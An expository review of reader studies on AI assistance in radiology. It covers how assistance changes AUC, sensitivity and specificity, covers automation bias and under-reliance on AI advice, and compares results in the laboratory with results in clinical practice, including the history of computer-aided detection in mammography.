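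| Study | AUC without and with AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, 61 readers | Significantly higher with AI | 94.3%, 96.8% | 46.7%, 50.1% |
| Prostate, 2026 study | 0.86, 0.87 | 89%, 87% | 73%, 73% |
| Brain tumour, Ruffle and colleagues | 0.729, 0.837 | 79.8%, 89.3% | 51.5%, 56.7% |
| Stroke, 2026 study | 0.848, 0.927 | 74.6%, 90.6% | 88.8%, 84.0% |

In the first prostate study, the ROC curve was higher with AI assistance. Sensitivity and specificity both increased, and the gains were similar at other operating points, so the benefit did not depend on one choice of threshold. The benefit was small, with two or three more cancers found for every 100 men with clinically significant disease. The second study detected no change in the curve or the threshold, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain as small as the one in the first. Its 95% confidence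 interval for the unassisted AUC runs from 0.73 to 0.96.

In a third prostate study, readers may have moved along the curve to a stricter threshold. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that, with AI, the share of readers' findings that proved to be clinically significant cancer rose from 67.2% to 77.2%, while readers found slightly fewer of the cancers. Both changes would also occur if radiologists only became more reluctant to mark lesions. Their discrimination could also have improved, but these two figures are not enough to show whether it did.

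The radiologists in Ruffle and colleagues' study discriminated better with AI, since both error rates fell and the average AUC rose by 0.108. Eight of the 11 became more accurate, one stayed the same and two became slightly less accurate. However, the gain is a poor guide to what AI would add to a routine examination, because radiologists normally see the contrast images and have little practice in guessing what those images would show.

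With AI, the stroke readers' sensitivity rose by 16 percentage points, from 74.6% to 90.6%, but their specificity fell to 84.0%, so part of the gain came from a more lenient threshold. The binormal model with equal spread gives a rough estimate of how much. The readers' unassisted results correspond to a separation of about 1.88 standard deviations between patients with and without a stroke. On the resulting ROC curve, relaxing the threshold until specificity fell to 84.0% would have raised sensitivity to about 81%. By this estimate, the more lenient threshold explains about seven of the 16 points and better discrimination explains the other nine.

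### Chest X-rays: a gain in one study and none in another

In *AI-assisted chest radiograph interpretation enhances diagnostic confidence and standardizes diagnostic accuracy* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 12 readers interpreted 400 chest X-rays with and without AI, 30 days apart. Ten were residents and two were radiologists who did not specialize in the chest. The X-rays were split equally among lung nodules, fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and controls. With AI, the AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.854 for nodules and from 0.896 to 0.948 for effusions. Specificity for nodules increased by 15.7% and sensitivity for effusions by 7.2%.

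Lemke and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, found that none of four commercial AI products consistently improved radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays. Their study in *Academic Radiology* covered 1,200 consecutive patients. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the cases five times, once alone and once with each product, with 14 days between sessions. For effusions and nodules, several pairings of radiologist and product were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false positives increased.

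With AI, three of the five Munich radiologists read significantly faster, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. The time saved may help a department that is short of staff. The added confidence is less clearly a benefit, because accuracy did not improve.

These results suggest that, at best, the radiologists moved along their ROC curves towards more lenient reading. They do not prove that discrimination stayed the same, because most consecutive patients do not have any given abnormality, so the number of correct answers mainly reflects false alarms. Some real nodules marked by the AI may also have been counted as false alarms, because the reference standard was the original clinical reports, supplemented by CT where available, and those reports may have missed them.

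The results may differ from those of Huang and colleagues because the software and readers were different, and probably also because the patients were chosen differently. When three-quarters of the images show one of three known abnormalities, the software has many opportunities to help readers and few to distract them. Images from consecutive hospital patients also show scars, implants, poor positioning and other conditions that software can mistake for disease.

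### Do radiologists with AI outperform the AI alone?

A radiologist who improves with AI may still be less accurate than the software. Several studies allow this comparison. One is a 2022 Korean study with 200 mammograms, five breast radiologists and five general radiologists, which appears in the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Another is *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026).

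| Readers | AUC unassisted | AUC with AI | AUC of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Singapore, junior residents | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mammography, Singapore, senior residents | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mammography, Korea, breast radiologists | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Mammography, Korea, general radiologists | 0.684 | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Mammography, 2026 study | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.859 |
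| Brain tumour MRI, Ruffle and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.837 | 0.908 |

(The Singapore AUCs are the rounded values in the abstract, which differ slightly from those in the paper's results.)

In all six groups, the average reader did better with AI than without it, but still did worse than the AI alone. The highest assisted AUC among Ruffle and colleagues' 11 radiologists was 0.909, about the same as the AI's 0.908. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, has similar results for five radiological technologists, who are not doctors. The assisted technologist had a higher AUC than both the AI and the unassisted technologist in only four of 30 combinations of technologist and type of bleeding.

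The stroke study is the most promising exception. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1% but a specificity of only 50.0%, so it raised false alarms in half of the patients without a stroke. Readers who used it had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 84.0%, so they evidently rejected many of its false alarms. However, the AI's figures give only one point on its ROC curve, and a stricter setting of the software might have come closer to the readers' result. The AI's specificity is also very uncertain because so few patients had no stroke.

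In principle, a pair should be able to beat its better member whenever the two make different mistakes. Consider the radiologist from the earlier invented examples, whose separation of 1.5 gives an AUC of 0.856, and an AI with a separation of 1.8 and an AUC of 0.898. If their errors are independent, the best weighted sum of their two levels of suspicion has a separation of

√(1.5² + 1.8²) = 2.34

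and an AUC of 0.951. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the same faint lesions are hard for both, the best combination reaches only 0.914. The possible benefit therefore depends heavily on how much the mistakes overlap.

Real data suggest that combining radiologists' readings with the AI's can be more accurate than using the AI alone. In the 2026 mammography study, a computed combination of the two reached an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.859 for the AI. Radiologists who saw the AI's output and made the final decision themselves reached 0.840, a gain of about 0.01 out of a possible 0.05. Ruffle and colleagues instead had the AI revise its prediction after receiving the radiologist's answer and confidence. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.908 to 0.914, although it was already more accurate than the radiologists.

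Radiologists have difficulty knowing when to believe the AI. In the Singapore study, consultants with AI assistance classified 84% of cases correctly. They disagreed with the AI in 319 of their 2,000 readings, and were right in 145 of these while the AI was right in 174. These published counts are consistent with the assisted readings, and they imply that the AI alone was correct in about 85% of cases. A consultant who could always tell which answer was right would have been correct in about 93%. Nobody could do that in practice, but the gap between 84% and 93% shows how much useful information the assisted decisions left unused.

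These comparisons don't show that hospitals could replace the radiologist. Readers in laboratory studies often lack the earlier images and clinical history that would help them in practice. They also use coarser ratings than the finely graded scores an AI product usually produces, which tends to lower the readers' empirical AUC. The choice of threshold can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. The Singapore investigators used the Youden index, which selects the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. If they calculated it from the study's own cases, the AI would do somewhat worse on new ones. Still, a hospital should not assume that a radiologist using AI is more accurate than the AI alone merely because the combination is more accurate than the radiologist alone.

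### Why are some gains so large?

The largest improvement among these studies comes from *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. The average AUC of 13 readers rose from 0.689 to 0.909, and their sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%. Specificity also rose, from 80.7% to 87.9%, so the readers were not merely labeling more scans abnormal. In mammography, most of the gains above are between 0.01 and 0.07. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, readers who start at 0.69 have far more room to improve than readers who start at 0.90.

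The Korean mammography study gives good evidence for this explanation because both groups read with the same software. The general radiologists' AUC rose by 0.149 from 0.684, while the breast radiologists' rose by 0.071 from 0.813. Sensitivity rose from 52.1% to 79.4% among the general radiologists and from 74.6% to 88.6% among the breast radiologists, and specificity hardly changed in either group. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the mean AUC of three less experienced clinicians rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI, while two senior radiologists had AUCs above 0.86 without it.

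Years of experience only roughly predict how much room a reader has to improve. In *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy*, a study of predicting dangerous brain swelling after stroke treatment, senior readers gained more AUC than junior ones (0.054 compared with 0.031). The evidence is thin, since the senior readers' sensitivity rose by only one patient, from eight missed to seven. But their AUC without AI was only 0.709, so even experienced readers may have much to gain when the task is hard for everyone. An unfamiliar task can also leave room to improve. In one study in Zhao and colleagues' review, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a question that usually goes to head and neck specialists. Their specificity rose from 48% to 96% with AI.

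In enriched case sets, the difficulty of the cases affects the gain from AI more than the share of cancers does. Half the women in the Singapore study had cancer, and the gains in AUC were still small. Another study in the review used 52 oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. Pacilè's study included some cancers that the original reader had missed, and the stroke study sampled from the quarter of cases that its investigators classed as challenging. Gains on such cases can be real but much larger than the gain for an average patient.

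Studies with weak safeguards against memory and second looks do not seem to explain the pooled gain either. When Zhao and colleagues excluded seven studies that had no washout or did not report the order of the readings, sensitivity still rose with AI from 61% to 74% and specificity from 81% to 87%. This result is only weak evidence about practice effects in the remaining studies.

Many investigators have ties to companies. The 2020 mammography study's lead author worked for Therapixel, which developed the software being tested. AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* describes a chest X-ray study that found higher sensitivity for all groups of readers. The study's investigators included consultants to Gleamer, which makes the product. Five of the 11 authors on Huang and colleagues' paper work in the AI laboratory of Quanta Computer, a technology company.

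A company can influence a result without misconduct by choosing which version to test, which cases to include, which readers to invite and which measure to report first. These studies cannot show how much these choices matter. The Therapixel study found an AUC gain of only 0.028, smaller than in many other studies. Lemke and colleagues' comparison of four products found no consistent gain, but it also used consecutive patients, so the difference from company studies could come from its cases. A fair test would compare company-linked and independent studies of the same product on similar patients.

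Selective publication could make the literature exaggerate the benefit of AI, even if every study is sound. Suppose AI truly raises the AUC by 0.02 and many teams measure this with a standard error of 0.015. Only gains above about 0.029 would be statistically significant, and about a quarter of the teams would obtain one. If journals published only those results, the average published gain would be about 0.039, nearly double the true gain. Some null results are published, including those of the Munich study and the second prostate study. But of the 34 studies that Zhao and colleagues found, 33 were peer-reviewed publications and one was a preprint, and such a search cannot find studies that companies or hospitals never wrote up.

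*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists reader studies behind products approved in Japan. In four of these studies, the AUC or a comparable figure of merit rose by 0.035 to 0.060 with AI (P < 0.001 in each). Manufacturers would have had little reason to submit a reader study that showed no benefit, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often AI fails to help.

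## Which radiologists benefit, and what happens when the AI is wrong?

A radiologist's AUC can rise with AI support even as the radiologist gets worse at recognising the diseased cases that the AI misses, because the AUC averages over all the diseased cases. Investigators can split the AUC into one part for the diseased cases the AI detects and another for those it misses, comparing both groups with the same healthy cases.

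Suppose a radiologist working alone has an AUC of 0.85 for both groups. With AI, it rises to 0.90 for the cases the AI detects and falls to 0.65 for those it misses, because the radiologist takes the absence of a mark as reassurance. The overall result then depends on how often the AI misses disease:

| Share of diseased cases the AI misses | Overall AUC with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.875 | +0.025 |
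| 20% | 0.850 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.825 | −0.025 |

If the AI missed 10% of diseased cases, a study would report a modest improvement, even though the radiologist now ranks those cases much less accurately. The same product would do harm at a hospital where it missed more than 20% of diseased cases. If AI helps some radiologists and hinders others, an average across them can hide this too.

### The Collab-CXR experiment

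Studying differences between readers requires many readers, but most studies have fewer than ten. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, Collab-CXR. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients and gave a probability for each of many possible findings, such as fluid around the lung or a rib fracture. The AI was CheXpert, a research model from Stanford University that uses only the image. It gave probabilities for some of the findings but did not mark their locations. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York provided the reference standard.

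The experiment had three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Cases each | Readings with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different cases, 30 with AI and 30 without |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | The same cases, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | The same cases, all without AI first and then all with it |

In design 1, the assisted cases may be easier or harder than the others. Design 2 avoids this, but its two-week gap is half what the FDA recommends. In design 3, any gain from AI includes the gain from a second look. All three designs varied whether the radiologist saw a summary of the patient's clinical history.

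In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but the clinical history did. They attribute the AI's lack of benefit to two errors by radiologists, who gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

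In an invented example, 20% of similar patients have a certain finding, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, so the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then gives a high score, which is also four times as common in patients with the finding. If the shadow and the score were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the score is high only because of the same shadow, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. A radiologist who assumes independence counts the shadow twice and wrongly arrives at 80%.

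Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets this error when the radiologist and the AI agree. If the radiologist treats the score as only twice as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, the estimate is 67% instead of 80%. This offset disappears when they disagree. Suppose the image looks normal to the radiologist, and this counts against the finding as strongly as the AI's score counts for it. The two should cancel out and leave the probability at 20%, but a radiologist who halves the weight of the score arrives at 11%.

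Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, hospitals should assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This fits the reader studies in which assisted radiologists did worse than the AI alone. But it is a strong conclusion to draw from one research model that displayed only probabilities. A mark on the image might help radiologists judge whether the AI had reacted to the same shadow they had.

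### Do weaker radiologists gain more?

Less accurate radiologists have more room to improve, so they might gain the most from AI. This is hard to test because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose two radiologists each read 80% of cases correctly on average, with or without AI. Each reads 20 cases without AI and 20 others with it. By chance, one gets 13 of the unassisted cases right and the other gets 19. Both can expect to get about 16 right with AI, so the first seems to gain three correct answers and the second seems to lose three. The AI therefore appears to help weaker radiologists and harm stronger ones.

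Investigators can avoid this by measuring ability and gain on separate sets of cases. On another 20 cases read without AI, both radiologists would again score about 16, so they would count as equally able and the false pattern would disappear.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, demonstrated the problem with 140 of the Collab-CXR radiologists, from designs 1 and 2. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they measured unassisted error and improvement on the same cases, each additional point of error seemed to bring 0.31 points more improvement with AI (P < 0.001). When they used separate cases, the association was no longer significant. They found the same pattern using AUC.

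The effect of AI varied among the radiologists. After a correction for measurement noise, error fell by an average of 0.47 points in the half who benefited more and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. Yu and colleagues could not predict who would benefit more, even when they combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09.

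### Accuracy and calibration together

A later analysis suggests that ability does matter, but that a second trait obscures its effect. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used all 227 radiologists and the 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. A probability above 0.5 counted as a positive answer, and an answer was correct if it matched the expert panel's average probability, classified using the same threshold. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, about one more correct answer in 190.

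The second trait is calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Confidence is the probability the radiologist gives to their chosen answer, so a probability of 0.1 for a fracture is 90% confidence that there is none. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points. For each patient, Martin measured both traits from the radiologist's unassisted readings of all the other patients, to guard against regression to the mean.

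The table shows how the accuracy gain from AI, in percentage points, changes when a radiologist is one standard deviation above average in accuracy or calibration.

| Analysis | Higher unassisted accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All designs, accuracy only | −0.34 (P = 0.052) | |
| All designs, both traits | −0.69 (P = 0.005) | +0.49 (P = 0.026) |
| Design 1, both traits | −0.75 (P = 0.061) | +0.48 (P = 0.174) |
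| Design 2, both traits | −0.41 (P = 0.004) | +0.15 (P = 0.302) |
| Design 3, both traits | −0.70 (P = 0.052) | +0.81 (P = 0.009) |

Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate or better calibrated, when the other trait was held constant. But accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. The published coefficients imply that a radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy is about 0.7 standard deviations above average in calibration. The two associations therefore partly cancel out when accuracy is analysed alone, and the coefficient for accuracy doubles when calibration is added.

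By these estimates, a radiologist whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average and whose calibration is one above would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7. Few radiologists fit either description, because accuracy and calibration usually go together.

One plausible explanation is that overconfident radiologists dismiss advice they need. Of two equally accurate, overconfident radiologists, the better calibrated one is less sure of their answers and may be readier to accept a correction. Martin's analysis shows only associations, so it cannot establish that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make AI more useful to them.

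The evidence for accuracy is stronger than the evidence for calibration. The association with accuracy has the same direction in all three designs and is significant in design 2, which compares the same cases and mixes assisted and unassisted readings within each session. The association with calibration is significant on its own only in design 3, where every unassisted reading came first. A radiologist who was tired or hurried during that first pass would do badly on all 50 cases and then recover, and measuring the traits on other cases from the same pass would not remove this effect. Two other measures of calibration gave associations in the same direction, but neither was significant.

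The accuracy measure is also limited because it applies one fixed cutoff to every reader and scores readers by their agreement with an expert panel. In any case, these traits are too weakly related to the gain to be used to decide who should have the software. Yu and colleagues suggest that a hospital may need to measure each radiologist's response to a product directly, on cases like its own.

### Errors in the AI's output

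Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the AI's prediction on a case was a better guide to whether it helped or hurt than any radiologist trait they examined. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings were in the worst group, compared with 176,130 in the best, so the AI's largest errors hardly affected the overall average.

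AI predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and moderately low ones even came with an improvement. This pattern would arise if radiologists tend to overestimate the probability of disease, because a prediction that is too low would pull them towards the right answer.

A mammography study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 examined automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract on the study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), describes ten experienced NHS readers. They interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial product that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 10 to 100. The investigators chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It had detected 26 cancers, missed 14, raised false alarms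 in 14 healthy women and correctly left 6 others unmarked.

| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with a false alarm from the AI | False positive fraction | 79% | 61% |

The fall in sensitivity is large and seems to have affected every reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a P value of 0.002, the smallest the study's test can produce with paired results from ten readers. It occurs only if all ten change in the same direction. The study included only 14 cancers that the AI missed, so it is less certain whether readers would do as badly on others.

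Readers raised fewer false alarms, which does not fit automation bias, because following the AI's wrong marks would have led them to raise more. A stricter threshold in the second round could explain both rows of the table. Sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the AI detected would help distinguish the two explanations, since a stricter threshold would lower it and automation bias would not.

The displayed scores may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader could reasonably have taken 35 out of 100 as a sign that cancer was unlikely, so the AI's false marks may have helped.

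Eye tracking offers some support for automation bias. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it (P = 0.03). The difference is small, and it may arise because readers search familiar images less thoroughly. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze did not change on cases where the AI was right, which familiarity alone would not explain.

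These figures do not show that the product lowered sensitivity overall. If we treat the medians as averages, a loss of 32 points on 14 of the 40 cancers would roughly cancel out a gain of 17 points on the other 26. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of less than four points on the cancers it detected would offset a 32-point loss on those it missed.

### What a split by AI correctness can show

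Separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong shows where gains and losses arise. A hospital that knows its own error rates can then reweight those gains and losses, as in the example at the start of this section. But a loss on the cases the AI gets wrong does not prove that radiologists rely on it too much.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the AI is right in 70 of them. If the radiologist cannot tell which 70, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, which raises the number of correct answers from 30 to 70. But on the 30 cases where the AI is wrong, the radiologist's accuracy falls from 100% to zero. An analysis of those 30 cases alone would make the policy look harmful, even though it improves accuracy overall. To demonstrate overreliance, investigators have to show that the radiologist would have been right more often by following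 the AI less.

Such a split also cannot establish that the AI's mistake caused the change. AI errors are not spread evenly across cases, and the cases the AI gets wrong may differ in many other ways from those it gets right. For two findings in Yu and colleagues' study, consolidation and bacterial pneumonia, radiologists improved more when the AI's error was larger. Worse advice is unlikely to have helped them, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from these patterns.

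Researchers can test the effect of AI errors more directly by choosing which results will be wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays and making 12 of those results incorrect. In a mammogram experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), incorrect BI-RADS categories attributed to AI sharply reduced accuracy at every level of expertise.

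A newer study, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, used subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the investigators shifted the AI's recommendation by one category in 30% of 200 mammograms, without telling the six radiologists. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 34%. When wrong advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 42% of cases and the two most experienced in 30%, though groups of two are too small for a firm comparison.

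Heat maps of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. The radiologists always did the readings with heat maps last, so practice may explain part of that improvement. Some radiologists might also have chosen the altered category without advice, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. An error rate of 30% is far higher than a clinical product would have, so the study shows that plausible wrong advice can sway radiologists but not how often this happens in practice.

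### Does feedback change how radiologists use AI?

If radiologists misjudge when to trust an AI, showing them its record might help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested this with eight radiologists who looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's answer for each and could then change their own. At least 30 days later, each received a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with AI. They then read 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty cases appeared in both rounds:

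| Results on the 50 shared cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.675 | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| First round, with AI | 0.711 | 85.9% | 56.2% |
| Second round, with feedback and AI | 0.708 | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| AI alone | 0.763 | 93.8% | 58.8% |

The feedback did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate than they had been with AI in the first round. They agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 78.4% of all second-round readings compared with 75.5% of final answers in the first. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the earlier display together, so either could account for the change.

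The radiologists relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. In the first round, they initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings, and the AI was right in 109 of these. They switched to its answer only 37 times. They chose fairly well when to switch, since the AI was right in 78% of the readings where they switched and 56% of those where they did not. But accepting every AI answer would have raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 69.3%, and they reached only 66.2%.

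In the second round, radiologists corrected 47% of the AI's missed cancers (15 of 32 readings) and 29% of its false alarms (46 of 160). Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists are better at catching the false alarms, but their counts support this only in absolute numbers, and there were far more false alarms to catch.

The AI's advantage is also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The AI gave only 50 answers on the 50 shared cases, but each answer seems to have been counted eight times, once for each radiologist. The confidence interval for its accuracy on those cases, 65.7% to 74.5%, is about as narrow as 400 independent answers would give.

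The feedback may not have been persuasive. It covered 75 cases, of which the AI had got 52 right and the average radiologist working alone about 47. A radiologist could easily attribute that difference to chance. After the second round, the radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.1 out of 5, down from 2.4 after the first, and their trust in it had fallen from 3 to 2.5.

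## Do gains in reader studies carry over to clinical practice?

Radiologists in a reader study have no patient waiting for the result, often have no earlier images, and see far more disease than usual. An improvement measured under these conditions is useful to a hospital only if it persists in everyday work.

### The laboratory effect

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread screening mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The set contained more cancers than ordinary screening does and included some mammograms that none of them had read before. The radiologists' decisions about whether to recall women for further tests were significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035) and varied less between radiologists (P < 0.01).

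Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a difference in the other direction. Ten Australian screen readers each reread 200 examinations they had reported in the clinic, and they tended to do somewhat better in the test. The choice of cases probably explains much of this. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design. A reader with a 70% chance of finding each of these cancers on any given day would, on average, find 14 of the 20 on rereading, with no change in skill. When five other readers interpreted one of the sets, their median sensitivity was 70%.

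The study by Soh and colleagues is more informative about agreement, which it measured with Kendall's W. For two readings, W runs from 0.5 when they are unrelated to 1 when they rank the cases identically. Agreement between clinic and test was almost the same whether readers took the test at their usual workstation (0.72) or in a laboratory (0.73). It was 0.69 when they did not have the women's earlier mammograms. When readers went through the same set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their two readings was still only 0.77. Most of the disagreement between clinic and test therefore looks like readers' ordinary inconsistency.

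Soh and colleagues suggest that two earlier studies found higher sensitivity in the clinic because readers had information there that they lacked in the reader study. This was the output of detection software in one study, and ultrasound and magnified views in the other.

If reading in a laboratory lowers radiologists' accuracy equally with and without AI, the measured benefit of AI is still correct. But if radiologists miss more cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, the measured benefit will be too large, because the software has more misses to correct. A test set with many difficult cases has the same effect.

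Comparisons between radiologists and AI working alone are consistent with this concern. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies in which the AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on digital mammograms, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists in reader studies. The AI had no such advantage over radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening examinations. However, the second comparison may favour the radiologists, because their original decisions determined which women had a biopsy. A cancer that the AI detected and the radiologists missed counted in the AI's favour only if it was diagnosed later.

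### Which measures agree between laboratory and clinic?

Samuelson and Abbey (2017), in *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit*, compared laboratory and clinical results across 20 breast imaging studies. The studies compared digital with film mammography, mammography with and without ultrasound, and digital mammography with and without tomosynthesis. The laboratory studies included 98 to 625 patients, and the largest clinical study included more than 450,000.

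They compared ratios, such as the AUC with the new technique divided by the AUC with the old one. Ratios are practical in screening, where nobody knows how many women had a cancer that every test missed. If M women have cancer and techniques A and B find TP(A) and TP(B) of them, the ratio of their sensitivities is

(TP(A)/M)/(TP(B)/M) = TP(A)/TP(B)

The unknown number M cancels out. For each measure, a chi-square test then gave the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if all the studies shared one true ratio:

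| Comparison | Sensitivity | False positive fraction | AUC | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital v film mammography | 0.17 | < 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Adding ultrasound | 0.003 | < 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Adding tomosynthesis | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Samuelson and Abbey conclude that the ratios of AUC and expected utility are reproducible between laboratory and clinic, while those of sensitivity and false positive fraction are not. For example, the invented product B from earlier improves a radiologist's discrimination, so the ratio of assisted to unassisted AUC is 1.08 whatever the threshold. The ratio of false positive fractions is 1 if the radiologist keeps the old threshold, but 0.42 if the radiologist becomes strict enough to find only as many cancers as before. If radiologists use the improvement one way in the laboratory and the other way in the clinic,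 only the AUC ratio stays the same.

The p-value of 0.04 for AUC in the first row is below the usual limit of 0.05, but it is weak evidence of a real discrepancy because Samuelson and Abbey did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if all the studies agreed, three tests of AUC would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower about 12% of the time. However, the first row compares digital with film, and the VIPER project also failed to reproduce the advantage that a clinical trial had found in that comparison for women with dense breasts.

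A high probability does not prove agreement either. None of the five clinical tomosynthesis studies reported an AUC, so the 0.87 depends on values that Samuelson and Abbey estimated from other results. They also caution that the error bars for false positives in some clinical studies are probably too narrow, which would exaggerate the disagreement on that measure.

None of the 20 comparisons tested AI. A new scanner changes the image, but radiologists interpret it much as before. AI support suggests an interpretation, so its effect depends on whether radiologists trust it. Their trust may change when cancers become rare and false marks common. The history of older detection software in mammography is therefore more direct evidence.

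### The disappointment of computer-aided detection

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on selected test sets. Much of the early evidence showed that the software could mark cancers, including ones radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

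The BCSC's registries recorded what happened in practice. Of 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, seven introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, and nearly all of them then used it for every screening mammogram:

| Seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | < 0.001 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | < 0.001 |
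| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 0.90 |

These figures look like a shift in threshold. In the binormal model with equal spread, the sensitivity and specificity before CAD correspond to a separation of 2.15 standard deviations between women with and without cancer. On that curve, relaxing the threshold until specificity fell to 87.2% would raise sensitivity to 84.4%, almost the same as the facilities' sensitivity with CAD. The estimate is uncertain because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, but nothing in the table suggests better discrimination.

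A separate analysis covered all 43 facilities and adjusted for differences in their patients and radiologists. The AUC was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it (P = 0.005), which suggests that discrimination was worse with CAD. This result is less certain than the rise in false alarms because the analysis compares facilities that differed in many ways and depends on treating BI-RADS categories as a rating scale, a practice that other researchers dispute.

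A larger follow-up found a smaller rise in false alarms. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006. At centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

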